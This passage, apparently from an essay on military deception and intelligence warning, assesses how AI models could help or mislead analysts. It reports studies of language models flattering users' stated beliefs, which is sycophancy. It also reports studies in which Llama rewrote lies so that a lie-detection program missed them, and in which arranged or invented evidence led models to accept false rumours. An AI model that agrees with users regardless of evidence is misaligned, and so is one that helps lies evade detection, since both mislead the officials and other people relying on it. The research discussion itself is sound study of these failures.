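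An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers varied between attempts than on those where it always gave the same answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, it added 26 points overall but 92 points on the ten questions where the model's answers were least consistent. Warnings of a surprise attack usually leave room for doubt, so a model's average score could greatly understate how easily an official could sway it.

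Some newer models seem to have learned to resist users who end a claim with "right?" Parikh asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to call a cat. Changing "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Nearly all the models agreed more often when the user added "maybe?" than "right?", whereas Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy towards confident users. An official therefore cannot rely on either a firm or a tentative tone to get an independent answer.

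### How a rational user goes wrong

A sycophantic assistant can mislead a user who is neither vain nor careless. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) imagine someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes that the assistant supplies a fair sample of evidence. When the user states a theory, an unbiased assistant ignores it and draws examples from the world as it is, so the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic assistant supplies examples that would be typical if the theory were true, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

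Suppose a hundred officials have seen evidence that makes a landing at site A 80 percent likely and one at site B 20 percent likely. Eighty of them tell an assistant that they expect A, and twenty that they expect B. Three-quarters of all reports point to the true site and a quarter to the other. But each official's assistant supplies reports as though that official were right, so three-quarters of them point to the site the official expects.

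After one report, belief in A averages about 84 percent among the eighty and 66 percent among the twenty. The average across all hundred officials is still 80 percent, so the group has learned nothing. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same whenever the theories people state are distributed in proportion to their probabilities on the original evidence. After many reports, eighty officials are almost certain of A and twenty are almost certain of B. If the landing is really at B, the eighty are wrong, whereas a fair sample would have persuaded all hundred of B.

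The researchers used a well-known puzzle to test the idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a theory and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, and 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule.

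With GPT-5.1's default behavior, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5 points out of 100. Results were similar when the model was instructed to confirm each participant's theory, with 8.4 percent finding the rule and confidence rising by 10 points. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points. More people dropped out of that group before giving a final rating, so the 57-point drop is less certain.

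The default model told people nothing false, but it misled them by choosing examples that matched their theories. The cause may not have been a tendency to please users, since a model can interpret a stated theory as a request for matching examples. Among participants whose model was instructed to praise them, 11.8 percent found the rule, so the obstacle was probably the choice of examples rather than the praise.

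Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model used measurably sycophantic language, but talking to it made people's decisions more accurate on average where there was a right answer. A more sycophantic version did less to bring people's choices closer together. The accuracy result may differ from the number puzzle result because an assistant that knows something about a subject can correct its user, whereas in the puzzle it contributed only examples.

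### Magruder's principle without an enemy

A deceiver who follows Magruder's principle learns what the target believes and supplies evidence for it. A sycophantic assistant can have the same effect with no enemy involved. The Allies had to break codes to find out what Hitler expected in 1944, but a user tells the assistant what they expect. The assistant can then reinforce that belief without false reports, by selecting genuine ones that support it.

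A sycophantic assistant reinforces whatever each user believes, true or false, whereas a deceiver reinforces one false belief that serves its purpose and tries to give everyone on the other side a consistent story. Two officials with opposite views might therefore get opposite answers from an assistant given the same file, and could discover the problem by comparing answers. Comparing reports would not have helped the German staff in 1944, because the invented divisions appeared in all of them.

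An enemy could also exploit a sycophantic assistant. If Stalin had asked one for signs that Hitler was bargaining, German agents would have needed to plant only a few convincing reports, because the assistant would have left out many of the contrary ones.

### Comparison with human advisers

Human advisers also tell their superiors what they want to hear, sometimes from fear, as Golikov did. A model has no career to lose, but the experiments show that it can give way even when the user makes no threat. The experiments do not show that models are more agreeable than human subordinates. The people who judged the quarrels in the study by Cheng and colleagues were strangers on the internet, with no reason to please the person asking.

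Subordinates mainly flatter their superiors, but a model may agree with a junior analyst as readily as with a president. If every analyst in a department used the same assistant, it could reinforce each one's first guess before the reports reached anyone senior. The Israeli analysts who privately disagreed with the official estimate in 1973 might have been less independent if each had first discussed it with such an assistant.

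Dissent from a person can also carry more weight because the person takes a risk by disagreeing. When Timoshenko told Stalin that he believed the German deserter, he had something to lose by being wrong. A model has nothing to lose, so a leader may dismiss its objections more easily, but may also be more willing to believe it when it agrees. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and about the same influence whether people believed it came from a person or a machine.

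A model has one clear advantage over a subordinate, who cannot forget what the boss thinks. An official can start a new conversation with the model and ask again without giving an opinion.

### Remedies and their costs

Asking neutral questions is one of the best-supported ways to reduce sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues compared ways of handling a user's statement, using a statistical scale where lower scores mean less sycophancy. With no intervention, the score was 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.51, and having the model rewrite the statement as a question before answering lowered it to 0.16. The lowest score, −0.55, came from having one model rewrite the statement as a question and another answer it. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than any of these methods.

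The two-model method works partly by hiding the user's opinion, but it may also hide what the user knows. For example, a minister may doubt a report because they have just spoken to a foreign leader. An agency would need to keep the minister's facts and remove only the conclusion, and the two can be hard to separate. Rewriting statements as questions can also leave a false premise in place, since a prompt like "When will Hitler present his ultimatum?" is already a question.

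Instructions to resist pressure have a similar drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses one for comparison: "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected many of its arithmetic mistakes only after somebody pushed back, and a model that followed such an instruction too rigidly might not recheck its work. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes this point about efforts to suppress sycophancy in general.

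A model may be more likely to keep a correct answer if its reasoning is on record before the official objects. Huang and Zhang tested this by placing different texts in the conversation as Sonnet 4.6's first answer. Objections raised the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer by 4 to 6 percentage points when the answer included its full working, and by 17 to 32 points when it didn't. But working that contained a mistake also made the model more likely to keep a wrong answer, and the benefit was uncertain when the researchers tried new problems.

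Developers can also change the training. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual single score with five, including separate ones for resisting pressure, keeping to the evidence and being correct. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on an outside test in which the user hints at an answer. Rewarding attention to evidence is meant to keep the model from becoming stubborn. Parikh's results suggest testing such a model on phrases absent from its training, since it may have learned to resist only familiar ones.

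Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, where endorsements scored one point too many, the penalty would be one point and the model would go on endorsing the belief 20 percent of the time. They prove that this is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they have not trained a model with it. To apply the penalty, developers must know which of the users' beliefs are false. Developers can look up how traffic lights work, but an intelligence service often learns only after an attack that a minister was wrong about the enemy's plans.

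## Procedures for detecting deception, by people and by machines

Keeping an official's opinion out of a question does not help if the analysts who prepared the file have already settled on an answer. Intelligence agencies try to guard against this by having analysts follow fixed procedures. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), invented by Richards Heuer, who had earlier explained why deceptions survive contrary evidence. The US government's primer on analytic techniques and a British Ministry of Defence handbook both include it.

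### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and all the significant evidence, then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. The analyst marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis and sets aside items that fit them all, since these don't help choose between them. The analyst favors the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, then checks whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and lists future events that would show it to be wrong.

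In October 1973 the table would have had one column for an Egyptian exercise and another for an attack. Troops at the canal were consistent with both, so they should have counted for little, but an analyst who considered only the exercise could have taken them as confirmation of it. The evacuation of the Soviet advisers' families was hard to reconcile with an exercise.

Counting the evidence against each hypothesis works badly when one of the hypotheses is deception. An enemy who is hiding things and planting reports could produce almost any evidence, so little of it counts against that hypothesis, which may rank first for that reason alone. The CIA analysts who decided that Iraq's missing laboratories must be "well hidden" reasoned in much this way.

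### Krypton gas and the false alarm rate

Stech and Elsässer (2004) argue in *Midway Revisited*, a paper from the American research organization MITRE, that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive. They say it encourages analysts to judge how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, without asking how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false.

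They imagine that sensors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. They write that krypton is a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst concludes that the country probably has a nuclear weapons program. The telltale krypton actually comes from reprocessing used reactor fuel, but this does not affect the argument. Engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines. If the country has many pipelines, sensors might well detect the gas even if it has no nuclear program.

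Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that the country has a program, and that a program would produce detectable krypton 90 percent of the time. If krypton would appear only 5 percent of the time without a program, detecting it raises the chance of a program to 67 percent. If pipeline testing makes krypton appear 60 percent of the time without a program, detecting it raises the chance to only 14 percent. The country might also release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbors.

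The criticism is partly unfair, because setting aside items that fit every hypothesis is a rough version of the same test. An analyst who had given pipeline testing its own column would have seen that krypton did not settle the matter. But the table doesn't protect against an explanation that nobody listed. Marking evidence "consistent" also doesn't record how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than another, and ACH has no step for the probabilities the analyst started with.

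### The counter-deception version

Stech and Elsässer's modified procedure, ACH-CD, includes hypotheses in which the enemy hides or fakes evidence. They wrote two programs that automate parts of it. For battles, the user enters the goals an enemy might have, and the program generates plans that would achieve them. For broader questions, such as whether Iran has a nuclear weapons program, analysts supply the hypotheses and the software adds one called "Other."

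The software then builds a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that connects each hypothesis to the events it would cause, and each event to the reports that might reveal it, with probabilities attached to the connections. For each pair of evidence item and hypothesis, analysts estimate *p*(*E*|*H*), the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *p*(*E*|not *H*), the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Four hypotheses and 18 items of evidence would require 144 estimates, and Stech and Elsässer call making these estimates the most time-consuming step.

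Finally, the program ranks possible observations by their likelihood ratio, *p*(*E*|*H*)/*p*(*E*|not *H*). Observations with high ratios are the ones to look for, but they are also the ones that an enemy carrying out the plan must hide and that an enemy with a different plan might fake. Observations with ratios near one, like the extra German divisions on the Soviet border in 1941, are not worth collecting. The ranking also includes events that don't happen, such as the German demands that never came.

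### One bad source or a coordinated deception

A false report may come from one unreliable source or from an enemy who controls several channels. Stech and Elsässer call the first local deception and the second global deception. They point out that an analyst cannot tell which it is from a single report. For example, an agent may invent a story to earn more money or because he works for the enemy. A photograph may show nothing because of fog or because of an enemy smoke screen.

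Comparing many reports can help distinguish unrelated errors from a coordinated deception. Errors caused by a greedy agent and a patch of fog are unrelated, so they should not form a pattern. An enemy who coordinates a deception makes the agents, the radio traffic and the photographs support the same story week after week. By this standard, Curveball was a local problem, while Garbo and the imitation radio traffic of 1944 were parts of a global one.

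But true reports also agree, so the analyst has to know how much the channels usually disagree. Suppose four channels are each right about 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All four should agree on only about 41 percent of events, and the chance of their agreeing on ten in a row would be about one in 7,000. If they did, something must be making them agree. An enemy might be responsible, or the ten events might have been unusually easy to observe. Agreement on minor details is therefore a better test than agreement on the movement of a whole army, which is easier to observe.

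R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, recommended checking how data varies, because faked data may have a normal average but vary too little or in the wrong way. He also advised analysts to examine anything odd through several channels and to stage operations that would force the enemy to reveal more.

In ACH-CD, analysts estimate how probable each report would be with and without a coordinated deception, and the network combines their estimates. It does not calculate how consistent the channels are. Stech and Elsässer acknowledge that the method still requires experience of how deceivers work. It also requires more than one independent channel, which the Germans barely had in 1944.

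### Midway from the Japanese side

In June 1942 Japan sent a fleet to seize Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific, and to destroy the aircraft carriers it expected the Americans to send in response. American codebreakers had worked out about 90 percent of the plan. The American carriers were already waiting near Midway, while false radio traffic suggested they were in the southwest Pacific. Aircraft from the American carriers sank four Japanese carriers.

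Stech and Elsässer used ACH-CD to reconstruct what Japanese analysts might have concluded. In exercises before the battle, the Japanese had considered three possible American responses, including an ambush. But they discussed them one at a time and never compared all three against all the evidence. The table shows the probabilities the network computed as the evidence came in. A fourth hypothesis, "Other," stayed at or below 1 percent.

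| American response | Starting estimate | April 1942 | May | June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sends carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Not surprised, and waits in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

Some of the evidence concerned the missing carriers, which radio intercepts placed in the southwest Pacific. The Japanese had not seen them there since May 17, and the carriers had no obvious purpose there. Other evidence came from Midway, where American patrols had begun flying 700 miles out instead of 500. The signs of concealment alone raised the probability of an ambush from 9 to more than 85 percent.

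This is a demonstration of the method rather than a test, because Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle had ended when they chose the evidence and the probabilities. They call the starting estimates "notional." Going from 9 to 98 percent multiplies the odds of an ambush by about 500. Their tally for ordinary ACH covered 18 items of evidence. If 18 items were independent, an average likelihood ratio of only 1.4 would produce that change, and people who know the outcome could easily overrate each item by that much. Some of the items also overlap, such as the lack of sightings and the lack of an apparent purpose.

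The ordinary tally was less dramatic, with ten items in favor of an ambush and seven against, compared with nine on each side for the response Japan expected. Those numbers would have shown only that an ambush was a serious possibility, but that was reason enough to reconsider the plan.

*Implementing Bayesian Statistics from an Analysis of Competing Hypothesis Framework*, a Purdue University poster by Curnett, applies the same idea to Normandy. Standard ACH gives a 77 percent probability for Calais, while a counter-deception version gives 85 percent for Normandy. Curnett also knew the answer in advance, and neither replay included a case without deception. If the American carriers really had been in the southwest Pacific, the same network might still have predicted an ambush.

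Stech and Elsässer's most practical suggestion, which does not depend on their probabilities, is that the Japanese could have pretended to attack towards New Guinea or Australia in late May. If the American carriers had failed to appear, the Japanese would have had good reason to think the radio traffic was false.

### How ACH fares with working analysts

In a controlled experiment, ACH did not make analysts more accurate. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the results for 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who averaged 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. The others took the course after the experiment.

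The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, gives a 46 percent chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and 31 percent for the next most likely tribe. Some totals for the untrained group in the table are smaller because the researchers could not judge every analyst's written work.

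| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well each fact told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the facts consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Gave a final answer that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. The training made analysts pay more attention to which facts mattered, but they mostly ignored the population figures, and ACH has no step for using them. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistencies. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts apply it after a short course, which is also how they would apply it at an agency.

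The task involved no deception, since the captive had supposedly taken a truth serum. It also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of more. Dhami and colleagues doubt that a method that failed on such a tidy problem would do better on a messy one. In many of the historical surprises, someone had already named the right hypothesis. The American estimate of 1962 discussed missiles, and Strong warned that the Germans might attack in the Ardennes. Those failures came from weighing the evidence badly, and this experiment did test how analysts weigh evidence.

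Across both groups, five analysts scored the facts consistently, and four of them chose the right tribe. Nine of the other 29 did. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that software could help by applying one scoring rule to every item. A network like Stech and Elsässer's needs far more estimates than the tribe problem did, so inconsistent scoring would be a larger danger.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

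Language models are good at suggesting explanations. In *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models proposed hypotheses for 988 cases reconstructed from scientific papers, accident reports, company filings and similar documents, with the conclusions removed. Another model compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs, and its overall ranking closely matched that of human experts. The hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all ranked above those taken from the experts' own documents.

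Zhong and colleagues also offered the models a dozen techniques from intelligence analysis, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of almost 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, more than 360 points separated the best model from the worst. In several of the records they examined, a model considered a number of explanations in its working but left most of them out of its answer. An agency should therefore keep the working, since an omitted explanation might describe the enemy's real plan.

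The ranking measured how well grounded, varied and useful the hypotheses were, not whether they were true. Evidence about an accident can also be confusing, but usually nobody has planted it.

A smaller comparison comes closer to intelligence work. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) tested GPT-4 on finding a fictional terrorist plot in 10 documents and compared its results with those of untrained people recruited online for an earlier study. The people found 17 of the key facts but only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When GPT-4 analyzed the documents in one go, it found 10 hypotheses, 6 of them in full, but mentioned only 6 facts, none with all the important details. When it worked through set steps, it found 9 facts and 3 hypotheses.

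GPT-4 is very old, and the test used only one small set of documents. The scoring also rewarded matches with the answer key without penalizing wrong guesses. But the results suggest a risk in relying on a model's summary. In one analysis, the model reduced a record of specific checks drawn on a named account to "financial ties," which is too vague for anyone to verify. An analyst looking for deception needs verifiable details, like the blocked route in Curveball's story.

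### Language models as judges of single statements

Models are much worse at telling whether a person is lying. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 written or transcribed statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and students' denials of cheating. About half were lies. The models were right 54.6 percent of the time, which is about as often as people are and slightly better than chance. They called 58.3 percent of the statements truthful, a mild bias towards belief.

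The researchers also told the models to apply one of seven theories of lying. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 percent, but the bias varied widely with the theory. Models using a theory that people are honest by default called 88 percent of the statements truthful, while those using a theory that liars avoid checkable details called only 32 percent truthful. Letting the models consult the main publications on each theory did not improve their accuracy. An intelligence agency that told a model to be more suspicious might likewise get more accusations without making them more accurate. The model would then reject more true warnings, as Heuer found with people.

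Programs trained on examples of lies do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 programs and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4 percent. Large language models, which researchers had mostly prompted rather than trained for the task, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical programs. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so it missed the newest models. Accuracy fell by almost five points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

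Even 74 percent accuracy would be of little use for screening intelligence. Suppose an enemy had planted 50 of 1,000 reports. A program that was 74 percent accurate on both planted and genuine reports would catch 37 of the planted ones and wrongly flag 247 of the 950 genuine ones. The programs also rely on how people word their statements, and intelligence reports often reach analysts in someone else's words. Curveball's reports had been translated twice before they reached Washington.

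An enemy could also use a language model to rewrite its lies. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 to reword personal stories so that a lie-detection program would misjudge them. Llama made lies pass as true in 91 percent of attempts, compared with 53 percent for people, but it made true stories look false in only 4 percent, compared with 52 percent. The study used only one detection program, but the result is another reason not to trust a report just because it reads like the truth.

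### False pictures built from true reports

A perfect lie detector would still miss much strategic deception. Before the Normandy landings, many of the details that Garbo and the other agents reported were true, and the Germans drew the false conclusion themselves. To catch this kind of deception, an analyst has to examine the connections between reports as well as the individual reports.

Language models often accept unsupported connections between accurate statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, collected 1,090 rumors from six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. For each rumor, they arranged accurate social media posts to suggest it without stating it as fact. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65 percent of the rumors. In one case, the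 posts mentioned a police officer's presence early in the attack and later his death. A model concluded that he had been the first victim, though nothing in the posts established the order of the deaths.

Acceptance stayed above 50 percent even when five copies of a model voted, and when another model reviewed their reports alongside the original posts. Copies that read the same posts and make the same unsupported inference do not provide independent judgments.

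A different check helped more. Hu and colleagues had a program look for at least one post that directly supported the claim and warn the model if it found none. This raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. An agency should treat such a warning as a reason to investigate the claim rather than reject it, because some correct conclusions also lack direct support, as the warnings of an attack in the Ardennes did.

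The check also fails when the enemy supplies evidence that directly supports the false claim. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models generally disbelieved false claims presented on their own. After the models read invented evidence designed to be hard to disprove, their average belief in the claims rose by 93 percent. On the most subtle falsehoods, GPT-5's belief rating rose from 1.9 to 3.9 out of 5. Belief rose less when another model first considered whether the evidence was meant to deceive. Before using this remedy, an agency would need to measure how often it made models doubt genuine reports.

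Garbo's message of June 9, 1944, directly supported the theory that an attack on Calais was coming, and a program searching for such support would have found it. The analyst would then have had to ask how probable the message was if no attack was coming. If the British controlled Garbo, they would almost certainly have sent it anyway.

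## Confusing the target or convincing it: which kind of deception machine analysis resists

The British used Garbo's message of June 9, 1944, to try to convince the German command of one false answer, whereas other deceptions keep the enemy unsure. AI systems might seem better suited to resisting confusion than false certainty, because they can read far more reports than a person can and consider many possibilities at once.

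### What each kind of deception requires

In ambiguity-increasing deception, according to Daniel and colleagues, the deceiver tries to keep the target's uncertainty high until the attack, whereas analysts usually expect an enemy's plan to become clearer as its preparations advance. This takes several false threats, each plausible and dangerous enough that the target cannot ignore it. The target may wait for more information, which gives the deceiver time, or spread its forces to cover every threat, which weakens the defense at the real point of attack.

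Misleading deception requires a single false story, convincing enough that the target commits its forces on the strength of it. If it works, the target concentrates in the wrong place and the deceiver meets less resistance everywhere else. Few commanders are sure enough to leave all other places undefended, so Daniel and Herbig treat the two kinds of deception as ends of a scale. They put Barbarossa near the misleading end. They put Fortitude South, the threat to Calais, about three-quarters of the way toward that end, because the Germans kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

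Martin (2008) adds in *Military Deception Reconsidered* that deception that misleads the enemy suits a force that has already chosen its best and most obvious course, while deception that increases ambiguity suits one with several options still open. The choice also depends on the enemy's leader. According to a 2019 U.S. Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), confusion typically works on indecisive, risk-averse leaders, and false certainty on strong-minded leaders who accept risk. Stalin fits this pattern only partly, since he was strong-minded but was trying to avoid a war.

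doc.surf's *military deception*, an encyclopedia article, describes Operation Bodyguard, the overall Allied deception plan of 1944 that included Fortitude, as beginning with confusion and ending with German certainty about Calais. Daniel and Herbig think deceptions usually change in the opposite direction, because a target that puts off the intended choice ends up confused. In 1944 the Allies were confusing and convincing the Germans at the same time. Threats to Norway and the Balkans made it hard for Hitler to decide which regions he could safely strip of troops, while the invented army in southeast England led his commanders in France to expect a landing at Calais. The encyclopedia's account therefore describes German beliefs about France better than it describes the whole plan.

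### Whaley against Wohlstetter

Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, blamed the surprise of December 1941 largely on noise, the mass of reports pointing to other dangers. Several American agencies held parts of the evidence, but nobody at the center put them together. Some parts got lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept others from circulating.

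Barton Whaley thought Stalin had the opposite problem. In his account, the ultimatum story removed the ambiguity from the German buildup, "making Stalin quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." On this view, more reports would not have helped, because Stalin already had a story that explained them.

Neither explanation is complete, even for its author's own case. Soviet intelligence contained a great deal of noise, including 14 different dates for the attack. Whaley also found that the expectation of an ultimatum apparently began as a rumor, which Hitler then encouraged. At Pearl Harbor, some of the noise was deliberate. Copple (2024) notes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Japanese land stations sent false radio traffic while the fleet sailed under radio silence, and that an American intelligence officer assumed the carriers were still in home waters. The foreword to Wohlstetter's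 book describes the main danger as "a poverty of expectations," which is closer to Whaley's view than her emphasis on noise suggests.

The disagreement affects how much AI would help. A system that combines every agency's reports should help a great deal if the problem is noise, but if the enemy has arranged the reports to support a single false story, the system may only piece that story together faster.

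### The seven cases compared

Copple uses a chain of steps from the scholar Thomas Mahnken to explain how warning fails. An intelligence service must observe what the enemy does, analysts must interpret it correctly, and leaders must decide to act and choose the right action. The table applies these steps to the seven cases, though several of the classifications are debatable.

| Case | Kind of deception | Belief that helped it | Where the failure lay |
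|---|---|---|---|
| Barbarossa, 1941 | Misleading | Hitler would deal with Britain first, or issue an ultimatum | Mainly Stalin's use of advice; also interpretation |
| Fortitude, 1944 | Misleading, within a wider plan to confuse | The main landing would come at Calais | Collection and interpretation |
| Ardennes, 1944 | Mainly concealment, with a cover story | Germany was too weak to attack | Interpretation; many front-line reports also went no further |
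| Cuba, 1962 | Mainly concealment, with false assurances | Moscow would not take so large a risk | Interpretation, then collection |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Misleading, with concealment | Egypt would not fight without stronger air power | Mainly interpretation; leaders also relied on an unsound promise of warning |
| Curveball, 2000–2004 | A private lie, with no state deceiver | Iraq had kept its weapons and hidden them | Interpretation, and failure to check the source |
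| Ukraine, 2022 | Mainly concealment, with denials | An invasion would cost Russia too much | Interpretation in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv |

Interpretation appears in every row, partly because of hindsight. Anyone who knows how a crisis ended can find reports that analysts should have read differently.

An existing belief contributed to the mistake in all seven cases. Magruder's principle is that a deceiver does best by strengthening such a belief, which is a narrower claim. The principle fits 1941, Calais and 1973 well, since in each case the deceiver supplied evidence for what the target already thought.

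The principle fits the Ardennes less well, because the surprise there depended more on radio silence than on the cover story, and an army can hide its plans without knowing anything about the enemy's beliefs. Cuba was similar. In *Deception*, a paper from the CIA's journal, Davis and Grabo (1972) count only two Soviet methods there, false statements and strict secrecy about the cargoes. Curveball fits worst, because no government chose his story to suit American beliefs.

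### Whether machines handle confusion better

A machine that can read every report has an advantage against ordinary noise. Suppose an intelligence service receives 1,000 independent reports about which of five sites an enemy will attack. Each report has a 25 percent chance of naming the true site and just under a 19 percent chance of naming each of the others. About 250 reports will name the true site and about 188 each wrong one, so a system that counts them all will pick the right site more than 99 percent of the time. An analyst who has time to read only 40, chosen at random, and picks the site named most often will be right less than half the time.

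Language models are also good at listing hypotheses, and faster analysis makes deception harder. Martin summarizes a rule from Charles Fowler and Robert Nesbit that the realism a deception needs depends on the opponent's sensors, its ability to analyze what they collect, and the time it has for that analysis. A decoy that fools a hurried analyst may be exposed by comparison with every earlier photograph of the same field.

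But an enemy can add to the noise on purpose. In the example, about 63 false reports naming one wrong site would erase the true site's lead. About 125 would give the wrong site as large a lead as the true one had, and the system that counted everything would pick the wrong site with high confidence. Language models can write such reports very cheaply, although the enemy still needs channels to deliver them. Grouping reports by source would help if a few agents sent them all, but less if the enemy controlled many channels.

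Physical decoys can be cheap too. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes how Ukraine confused Russian forces in 2022 with rudimentary decoys, and explains that such decoys lead an enemy to waste expensive munitions. Ukraine has since begun using decoys that resemble real equipment to several kinds of sensor.

More basically, even the correct answer may be of little use. If the enemy makes the same visible preparations opposite all five sites, every report is equally probable whichever site is real, and the best forecast is 20 percent for each. A commander who spreads ten divisions accordingly will have two where the enemy lands. The deceiver has got what it wanted even though the forecast is perfectly calibrated. A low threshold, such as the 5 percent suggested earlier for mobilizing, would not help, because all five sites exceed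 it.

Uncertainty does less harm when the question is whether an attack is coming at all. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent can mobilize, and the same reserves will be useful wherever the attack falls. But leaders may wait for a firmer answer. Copple thinks the American commanders in Hawaii did this in 1941, despite several warnings. A model that reported "uncertain" every day could encourage the same delay. It would be more useful if it also listed precautions that make sense under every hypothesis, such as keeping a mobile reserve within reach of several sites.

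### Why false certainty depends on the starting belief

When a cover story explains a buildup as well as the truth does, as in 1941, reports of more troops should hardly change the estimated chance of attack. A model that started at 2 percent would still be near 2 percent after reports of a hundred divisions, and one that started at 20 percent would still be near 20. If the threshold for mobilizing were 5 percent, only the second model's estimate would meet it, even though both models had updated correctly on the same reports.

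Whether a machine resists false certainty therefore depends heavily on where its starting belief comes from. A model trained on an agency's own reports may begin with the agency's conception, and a model given its user's opinion may agree with it. Models can also differ, as they did over the American buildup near Iran in February 2026. An agency could compare several models to see how much an estimate depends on the starting belief, but models trained on similar text might make the same mistake.

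In one respect, a deception that creates false certainty is easier to test than one that creates confusion. A single false story implies that specific events will follow, such as German demands on Stalin or a second landing at Calais. A machine can list these events and check for them every day, whereas a human analyst might stop out of fatigue or embarrassment. This works less well against confusion, because the deceiver can drop any one threat and keep the rest.

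The idea that machines handle confusion better than false certainty holds for ordinary noise, but nobody has shown that it holds for confusion an enemy creates. None of the experiments in earlier sections compared the two kinds of deception directly. Several gave models evidence for one false answer, and the models often accepted it. The experiment with conflicting documents came closest to testing confusion, but no adversary had designed the conflict.

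A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could make two versions of one file of genuine reports, adding the same number of planted reports to each. The planted reports would all support one false answer in the first version and be divided among several in the second. Models and human analysts would then give probabilities and allocate forces. Both tasks are needed because a deceiver can succeed against a forecaster whose probabilities are sound.

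### The missing failures

Most of what historians know about deception comes from cases in which it worked. Martin reports Whaley's view that nearly all deceptions have succeeded, but failed ones may leave little trace, because the target ignores them and the deceiver has no reason to publicize them. The Allied pretense of a landing in France in 1943 is one of the few well-documented failures.

Whaley's way of finding cases also affected his results. In the 2007 introduction to *Stratagem* (1969), he recalls that about halfway through the research he began looking closely for deception, "even faint hints" of it, whenever a source reported surprise. He then looked for confirmation in independent sources. This rule makes sense for catching deceivers, but it makes deception easier to find where surprise occurred than where it did not. Davis and Grabo's paper reports his finding that deception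 was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 percent of strategic surprises, while the attacker's secrecy explained only 4 of 61. The search rule may have raised the first figure and lowered the second, so successful concealment, as in the Ardennes, may be more common than these figures suggest.

### Gat's argument that surprise always succeeds

Gat makes the stronger claim that every strategic surprise attempted in the twentieth century succeeded. He counts only attacks that opened a war, and lists 13, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. His list includes Barbarossa and the Yom Kippur War but excludes Normandy and the Ardennes because they came during a war. Defenders are more alert then, and surprise sometimes fails, as it did at Midway.

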